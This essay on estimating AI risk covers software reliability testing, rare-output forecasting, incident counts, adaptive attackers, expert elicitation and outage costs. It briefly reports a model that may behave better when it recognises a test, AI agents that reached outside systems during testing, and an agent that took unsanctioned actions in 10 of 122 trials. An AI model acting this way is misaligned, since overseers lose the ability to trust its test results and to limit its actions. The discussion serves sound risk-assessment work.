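Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before they faced it with AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. On average, such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a failure to 114 years.

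Software developers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the target this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd appeared.

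Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the waits between failures become so long. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining bugs cause failures less often and fixing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

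They also calculate what a failure-free period shows to someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running without failure for another 1,000. An observer with strong prior beliefs could be more confident, but would need evidence for those beliefs from outside the test.

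A developer's good reputation adds only limited confidence. If all n earlier products of the same method met the target, and the observer again begins with no opinion, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes out of ten. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

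Neither paper claims that testing is useless. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that handles a single input a day. The control-room assistant makes about 23 recommendations an hour, and computers can run many copies of it at once, so collecting three million test answers may well be practical. The difficulty is that someone has to judge whether each answer is right.

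Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reached a similar view when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging the answers now mattered more. If the checkers accept every wrong recommendation that looks convincing, three million "clean" tests show only that the assistant rarely makes obvious mistakes. Another AI model would be a cheaper checker but might have the same weakness.

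Other writers had cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone could demonstrate, often one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini deny having said this, and write that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They also reject the conclusion that regulators should accept good engineering practice in place of probabilities. Nobody can say which practices are good enough, they argue, without some estimate of how often systems built that way fail.

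Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, they may miss opportunities to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Others have questioned the need for such extreme reliability, as Bishop does in the title of *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*. The water utility's software probably doesn't need it, because the mechanical lock would do more for safety than any feasible amount of software testing, and engineers can test the lock.

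Official targets have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini note that the automatic protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for a reactor 20 years earlier. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini observes that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are improbable enough often turn out to be wrong.

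### Why AI models break the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that the results are independent and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can fail for an AI model, and more tests of the same kind will not fix that.

Suppose 1% of the questions that operators ask concern floods, and the assistant gives harmful advice in 5% of those cases. It would make 100 harmful recommendations a year about floods alone, for an expected loss of $70,000. If none of the test questions mentioned a flood, the utility could run three million tests without finding the problem. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on the environment it is used in, and that engineers could not use results from one environment to predict failures in another. Predicting failures is harder still for a general-purpose model because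 its users keep finding new things to ask.

Correlated errors reduce the effective size of a test set. If the 3,000 test questions were 100 basic questions, each worded 30 ways, and the assistant gave the same answer to every wording of a question, the utility would in effect have run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the error rate would be 3% instead of 0.1%, and the expected loss at that rate would be $4.2 million a year.

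Different systems can also make errors on the same inputs, which matters if the utility has several models vote on each recommendation. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

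A short trial would probably not reveal that software versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could watch for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would estimate three joint failures in 10 billion hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

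After a model update, the old record may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. To be confident in the repaired program, engineers have to run it for a long time without failure. If the utility's vendor releases a new version every three months, each version makes only 50,000 recommendations before the next one replaces it. Even if a version made no errors in that time, engineers could conclude only that its error rate is below about one in 17,000.

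A utility can reasonably give the old version's record some weight when it sets its prior for the new one. But it should be able to say how the two versions are alike, beyond sharing a product name.

A model may also recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests than in real use, the test results describe only its behaviour in tests. This is worse than a gap such as the missing flood questions, because adding questions won't help if the model recognises those as tests too. Testers can make the tests more realistic by copying questions from real logs, and the utility can keep checking a random sample of recommendations after installation. Neither measure proves that the model can't tell tests from real use.

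### Forecasting rare outputs

A test normally records only whether an answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful answer on any given try. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries would almost certainly look safe in a single trial, but the measured probability would show how likely a harmful answer is.

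The method has four steps:

1. Estimate this probability for every prompt in the test set, by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the highest probability rises with the number of prompts.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts that people will send in real use.

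The curve comes from the mathematics of extreme values. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by a roughly constant factor, bringing it closer to zero. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in 160,000, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 8,100. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −12 and −9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives −6.75, or about one in 850 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and another step gives about one in 160 for the worst of 100,000.

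To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions from a Claude model. They made forecasts from small samples of the prompts and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over a wider range of settings, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. If the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors that large might not matter, but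 a user can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from a large number of prompts, which is closer to what a risk calculation needs. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. For example, 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer would produce at least one about 86% of the time.

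Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of information anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The experiments extended the curve by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 3,000 tests to the utility's 200,000 recommendations a year is a factor of 67, which is within that range, but reaching an event that happens once in a billion recommendations would take a factor of more than 300,000. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at larger scales, but nobody has checked it there, and they didn't test it on wrong operating advice.

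They also assumed that real prompts would come from the same population as the test prompts, so the method would miss the flood questions too. They did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model's answers. They suggest applying the method to live traffic, so that a developer would see the worst probability rising before a failure occurred. This would make unrepresentative tests less of a problem, but the developer would have to release the model first.

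### Incident databases and new kinds of incident

Another way to estimate likelihood is to count past incidents. Public databases of AI incidents are useful for finding scenarios that an analyst might have overlooked. However, a base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure that produced them, and these databases usually supply only the number of events.

Suppose a database lists 50 cases in which an AI assistant gave harmful advice to a water utility. If such assistants had made 10 million recommendations in total, the rate would be one in 200,000. If they had made 10 billion, it would be one in 200 million. Airlines keep records of flights and hours flown, but AI developers rarely publish how often people use their models for a given task.

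The true number of cases may also be higher than 50, because operators may never notice an error or may prefer not to report it. If utilities report only 1% of cases, the true number is 5,000. Trends are also hard to interpret. If reports double in a year while use of the assistants quadruples, the rate per use has halved, provided that the share of cases reported stays the same. A regulator could make these estimates more reliable by requiring both incident reports and usage figures.

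Even a perfect database cannot show how likely an event is if it has never happened before. In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) reached outside systems while developers were testing them. There was little or no earlier record of this, so an analyst relying on past frequencies would have given it a probability of zero or close to it.

The Bayesian estimates change more sensibly after a first event. If a developer had run 1,000 comparable tests without such an incident and then saw one in the next test, the Laplace estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 0.2%, while the observed frequency would jump from zero to 0.1%. But both figures depend heavily on the tests being comparable. Older agents may have been unable to reach outside systems at all, in which case a thousand clean tests of them provide very little evidence about a new one.

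Researchers can run their own trials to count both failures and attempts. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed an AI agent taking unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is a rate of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent.

The institute ran these trials with safeguards off, and the 8% rate applies only to that model, those tasks and those conditions. Multiplying it by the number of times customers use the model would not give a yearly number of incidents. The rate could be one factor in such an estimate, but the analyst would also need to know how often real users create similar situations and how often the safeguards fail in them. An interval of 4% to 15% covers only the uncertainty from having 122 runs, and the difference between the trials and ordinary use could easily matter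 more.

### Attackers who adapt

Accidents don't respond to the utility's precautions, but attackers do. Analysts of terrorism and sabotage often use a version of the formula with three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for the risk of an attack multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula in 2008. Attackers choose their targets partly by looking for weak defences, so the threat to a site depends on its own vulnerability and that of every other site they might choose. An analyst who treats the threat as a fixed number may recommend the wrong defence.

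Suppose a criminal group attacks the water utility once a year, and a successful attack costs $10 million. An attack on the control room would succeed 40% of the time, and one on a remote pumping station 30% of the time. The group has always chosen the control room, so the analyst sets the threat at 100% for the control room and zero for the pumping station:

- control room: 1 × 0.4 × $10 million = $4 million a year
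- pumping station: 0 × 0.3 × $10 million = $0

The utility spends its whole security budget on the control room and cuts the chance of success there to 10%. The group moves to the pumping station, where it succeeds 30% of the time. The total risk is then $3 million a year, although the formula puts it at $1 million. If the same budget could have reduced the chance of success to 20% at both sites, the risk would have been $2 million wherever the group attacked.

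Cox instead proposes working out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the attacker's best option least harmful. This requires the analyst to know something about what the attacker wants and can see. A group that doesn't know the control room has been improved may keep attacking it, while one that finds out may give up or move to another utility.

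AI makes a fixed threat figure even less reliable. Jackson and colleagues observe that established frameworks for cybersecurity risk assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable, and can't account for rapid changes in what AI allows attackers to do. A pumping station that was too much trouble to attack last year may be easy to attack with this year's AI models.

The utility can still use probabilities, as long as it says which defences each one assumes. "A 30% chance of an attack on the pumping station if we strengthen only the control room" is a meaningful estimate. Past attacks provide little evidence for it, though, and the utility would probably have to ask specialists.

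## Estimating likelihood by expert judgement

Suppose the water utility worries that an intruder could take control of its AI assistant and change what it recommends. This has never happened there, so the utility has no rate to work from, and it can't stage a thousand realistic attacks to find one. It can still use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities or quantities from specialists, in this case people who know about such attacks.

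Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that natural resource managers often get expert judgements by informal and largely untested methods, despite evidence that structured methods work better. They blame this on a shortage of worked examples.

### How an elicitation works

The analyst starts by writing a question that will have a definite answer, such as "What is the probability that an outside attacker will alter the assistant's recommendations during 2027 and cause $10 million of damage, if we keep our present defences?" "Could somebody hijack the assistant?" is useless, because the answer is obviously yes. Small differences in wording can change what a number means. If a survey asks what share of engineers will call the assistant unsafe in 2030, an answer of 30% is a forecast of engineers' opinions, not the probability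 that the assistant is unsafe.

Each expert then reads the same evidence and answers privately, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which SaferAI used for its cyber panel, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. According to SaferAI's cyber study, letting experts set the range before rating their confidence in it reduces bias in those ratings.

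The analyst has to convert the experts' ranges to the same level of confidence before comparing them. If an expert's best guess is 1%, and she is 60% confident in a range of 0.5% to 3%, a common method multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end of the range by 90/60. This gives a rough 90% range of 0.25% to 4%.

Next, the experts see each other's estimates and reasons, usually without names, and discuss the largest differences. One may have counted intrusions that do no damage. Another may know of an attack on a similar plant that the others haven't heard about. The experts then revise their estimates privately, and the analyst combines them.

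In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts exchange judgements anonymously over several rounds, traditionally aiming for consensus. IDEA is a modified Delphi with one discussion between two rounds of estimates. Murray and colleagues note that its experts don't have to agree, or even change their first answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used IDEA to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware with an AI model's help. The discussion served to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. This seems a better aim than consensus, since a panel may agree on 1% out of fatigue rather than because its members found an argument convincing.

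*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposes that AI developers use the Delphi technique before important decisions, for example to estimate whether releasing a model would provoke competitors into a specific action. It also warns that the technique can take a long time, and that nobody should take the results at face value, because forecasting unprecedented events is especially hard.

Language models can make expert elicitation faster. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), they simulate both the experts and the mediator, so an analyst can change one piece of evidence and repeat the whole process. Human experts would remember their first answers, which could influence their new ones. But five personas simulated by one model may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

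### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts answer the utility's question with 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 20%, and still disagree after discussing it. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural aggregation, in which the group itself settles on a number, from mathematical aggregation, in which the analyst applies a formula. The choice of formula makes a large difference here:

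| Formula | Combined probability | Expected loss from a $10 million attack |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.4% | about $440,000 a year |
| Median | 1% | $100,000 a year |
| Geometric mean | 0.46% | about $46,000 a year |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the utility thinks one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. But the expert who said 20% accounts for 90% of the result, and without her the mean would be 0.53%. The utility should therefore find out whether she knows of a real weakness or misread the question.

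The median is the middle answer, so one careless or exaggerated estimate can't move it far. It is a good summary of what a typical panellist believes, but it doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. It would still be 1% if the highest answer had been 2% or 90%. If the expert who said 20% may well be right, using the median leaves out most of the expected loss.

For the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the five probabilities and takes the fifth root:

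(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0046

The geometric mean treats the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%. That is reasonable if experts tend to be wrong by some factor, as they often are with small probabilities. However, it is very sensitive to low answers. If the lowest answer had been 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.18%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other answers.

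Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds instead, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. This ensures that the combined chances of an attack and of no attack add up to 100%. Also, if a new report doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too. For these five experts, the method gives 0.48%.

The three figures in the table use the same five answers, yet the highest is nearly ten times the lowest. A report that gives "the panel's estimate" should name the formula used, which matters more than most of the report's evidence, and print the five answers.

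### How well calibrated experts are

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events she calls 10% likely actually happen. One event is never enough to check this, but researchers can score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81.

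In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament had 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 whose outcomes are now known.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four tests of AI ability, and experts 24.6%. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because faster progress in AI generally would cause all of them. But the participants weren't pessimistic about all technology, since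 they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasts from either group were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, which is good evidence for asking a group.

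*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that discussion changed few participants' minds during the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. In the institute's later *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

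#### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts are better calibrated than others, the analyst can give them more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for doing this. The experts first give ranges as answers to "seed" questions. The analyst knows the true answers, but the experts don't. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim. They also get more weight for narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well by always answering "between 0 and 100%".

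Suppose the utility asks experts ten seed questions about past cyberattacks and requests a 90% range for each answer. One expert's ranges contain the true answer nine times, and another's only four times. A well-calibrated expert would capture four or fewer answers only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the second expert gets almost no weight.

The method assumes that the seed questions test the same skill as the real question. The tournament gives reason to doubt that they can do so for AI catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so weighting participants by that accuracy would have done little to show which long-term view was right.

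### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate. It published the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

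The estimate came back down when experts assumed safeguards were in place. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 0.4% if developers also made their models harder to trick into giving dangerous help and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level on the test only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. An expert who had estimated a likelihood of 1.5% if AI reached that level should then have raised her overall estimate to 1.5%, unless the early date changed her mind about what the test showed.

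A second estimate used a simple model, historical cases and expert judgement. In one version of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps many more science graduates to make pathogens and plan attacks. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In both studies, then, AI multiplies the risk by roughly five to seven. Their agreement is only modest evidence because both rely on expert judgement about much the same facts.

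#### A forecast that researchers could check

Nobody can quickly check a forecast of a rare epidemic, but researchers can check forecasts of the steps that lead to one. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The forecasters estimated how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks:

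| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The multiplier of 1.4 mentioned earlier comes from the same trial but applies to success at a typical single task. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and one trial.

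Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but here they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Raising every AI risk estimate to correct for the first error would have made the second worse.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. The change is small for such a surprising result, but reasonable if novices' skill is only one of several things that determine the risk. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

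### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries about AI as a whole. The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

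The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm might be over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

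They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and companies carry on as they are without adding any measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are four of the risks and their average chances of catastrophic harm:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
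| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five still exceeded 10%, and all 24 exceeded 5%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

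The researchers also warn that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how much the average might vary if they recruited a different group of similar experts. If such experts generally overestimate or underestimate the risk, the true risk could lie far outside the interval.

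Readers also cannot combine the estimates for the 18 risks into one overall probability. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring a high overall probability, because they never asked the experts for one and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so an attack with an AI-designed weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

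#### Why the tournament's figures are lower

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The lower figure matches the superforecasters' estimate in the 2022 tournament, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Even the higher figure would have to be almost 30 times larger to reach 10%.

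Much of this gap may come from how the two groups defined a catastrophe. As Saeri and colleagues point out, the tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, while their panel's required one million. Their panel could also call an outcome catastrophic if it cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Finding out how much of the gap this explains would require asking both groups the same question.

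The timing and the type of average also differed. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the institute usually reports medians, whereas Saeri and colleagues report means. For the panel of five in the earlier example, the median is 1% and the mean is 4.4%.

The participants also differed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists are specialists in AI risk without a proven record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Each panellist also answered only about their own areas, where they may be especially concerned. However, Saeri and colleagues say that their results are within about a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is still the difference between 10% and 1%, and the study is much better evidence that specialists are seriously worried than that either number is right.

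### False precision and later scoring

Numbers like these can make a guess look like a measurement. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that the likelihood scores companies give their own AI systems are too subjective to trust. People are optimistic about their own projects and stick too closely to the first estimate they hear. They also have a reason to rate risks low, because a high rating may delay a launch. Saeri and colleagues' volunteers may have the opposite bias, so it matters who gives the estimates.

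Murphy and Matthews propose replacing such scores with 64 factors that an assessor can check. The assessor asks whether anyone has tested the model for bias, whether the use is new, and how often similar incidents have happened, rather than how likely the model is to treat some groups unfairly. This is a good way to collect evidence, but turning the factors into a probability still requires expert judgement about how much each one matters. The utility could instead give the completed list to its five experts before they make their estimates.

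The best reply to the charge that numerical estimates are falsely precise is that verbal estimates hide more disagreement. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial, the middle half of their estimates of the yearly risk of a large epidemic ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Forecasters across that range could all have agreed that such an epidemic was "unlikely". The median of 0.3% is misleading only if a report gives it without the range.

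Numerical estimates also let researchers check which experts were wrong, as they did with the virologists. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers who run trials on rare diseases, recommends comparing experts' estimates with the trial data once the data are available. This works well for events that happen soon or often, but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first estimate by 20 to one.

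The Delphi estimates are easier to test because they are so high. Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of events, even if the events are correlated. From the panel's estimates, the expected number of the 24 risks that cause a catastrophe by September 2030 is at least 1.8 under business as usual and at least 1.2 with mitigations. If none did, this would count against the estimates, although not decisively, since one stroke of luck could prevent several catastrophes. Judges would also have to agree on whether some of the less tangible harms had happened.

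The utility has to act before anyone can score its experts' estimates. A device that would prevent the hijacking is worth buying at $30,000 a year whichever of the three averages the utility uses, so the experts' disagreement doesn't matter. At $200,000 a year, the device is worth buying only if the utility uses the arithmetic mean. In that case, the utility should try to find out why one expert said 20%.

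## Estimating the consequences

The utility's five experts estimated how likely an intruder was to hijack the assistant and do $10 million of damage, a figure the utility had chosen for them. A real hijacking might only embarrass the control room staff, or it might leave a city without water, so its consequence is a range of possible losses, each with its own probability.

Many assessment forms have room for only one loss, and the answer depends heavily on which one the assessor enters. For the two harmful recommendations that the operators act on each year, the answer could be anything from $40,000 to $1 billion:

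| Loss the assessor enters | Loss per error | Loss from two errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Average | about $70,000 | about $140,000 |
| Worst credible | $500 million | $1 billion |

Only the average loss gives the right expected loss. The typical loss leaves out the disaster. The worst credible loss is useful, but it should be multiplied by the likelihood of the disaster, once in 5,000 years, not the likelihood of an error. An assessor can easily multiply the wrong two figures on a form with the questions "How often do errors happen?" and "How bad could one be?" Assessors also differ in what they find credible. One engineer's worst case may be a burst pipe, and another's a poisoned reservoir.

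Assessors can enter a distribution instead of choosing a single severity rating. Saeri and colleagues asked for distributions in their Delphi survey because a single rating would have hidden each expert's uncertainty. An average can also hide differences in the chance of a catastrophe. On the survey's 1-to-5 scale, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both had an average severity of 3.49, but the experts put the chance of a catastrophe about five percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities.

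### The same error in three places

Suppose an AI model gives 16 bar as the safe pressure for an old water main that can take only 10. The utility that runs the main uses the model in its customer chatbot, its maintenance planning tool and its control-room assistant.

A customer who gets the wrong figure from the chatbot cannot change the water pressure, so almost nothing happens. The planning tool puts the figure into the plan for a pressure test three weeks away, and engineers review the plan before anyone touches the pipe. If they miss the mistake, the test bursts a section that the crew has already shut off from the network. In the control room, an operator who gets the figure raises the pressure within minutes, and the main bursts while it is supplying 250,000 people.

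| | Chatbot | Maintenance planner | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | None | Proposes work for a crew | Operators act on its advice at once |
| Time to catch the error | Hardly matters | Three weeks | Minutes |
| Spread to other services | None | None | Hospitals, fire hydrants, businesses |
| Reversibility | Correct the answer | Replace a length of pipe | Days or weeks of repairs |
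| Loss | Close to zero | About $20,000 | Tens of millions of dollars or more |

The model could have the same error rate in all three places, so a severity rating for the model alone is of little use. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces. The utility can also reduce the harm without improving the model, for example by fitting a valve that releases excess pressure. If the utility let the assistant change the pressure by itself, operators would lose the few minutes in which they might object.

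Industry labels are too coarse to capture these differences. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, and the experts rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. But the study treats trade, transportation and utilities as one sector, so a waterworks gets the same rating as a shoe shop, and that rating covers both the waterworks' chatbot and its control room.

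Disruption to other services often matters more than damage to the equipment. In December 2015, flooding cut the power from a substation in Lancashire, England, to 60,987 consumers. *Stochastic Counterfactual Risk Analysis for the Vulnerability Assessment of Cyber‐Physical Attacks* describes "complete disruption" of digital communications, health care, banking, transport and other services, because the networks below the substation had no other source of power. An analyst who counted only the repair costs would have left out nearly all of these consequences.

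Water systems need electricity, so an AI error at a power company can also cause a water outage. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* lists water, transport and telecommunications among the services that even short blackouts can interrupt. Longer blackouts also disrupt supply chains and force businesses to throw goods away.

### What an outage costs

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes standard dollar values for the loss of basic services, which grant applicants use to justify projects that reduce disaster damage. FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) puts the loss of drinking water at $138 per person per day in 2022 dollars. FEMA endorses the figure only for its own grant programmes, but analysts elsewhere can follow the same method.

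About $64 of the $138 is lost business activity. FEMA takes each industry's daily output per person and multiplies it by an importance factor, meaning how much of that output depends on water. Makers of durable goods produce $12.56 per person per day and have a factor of 0.7, so their loss is $8.79. Finance and real estate have a factor of 0.2. The factors come from a 1991 publication that nobody has updated.

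The other $74 is the loss to residents. FEMA calculates most of it from what people would pay to keep their water:

W = [η ÷ (1 + η)] × P × Q × [1 − (B ÷ Q)^((1 + η) ÷ η)]

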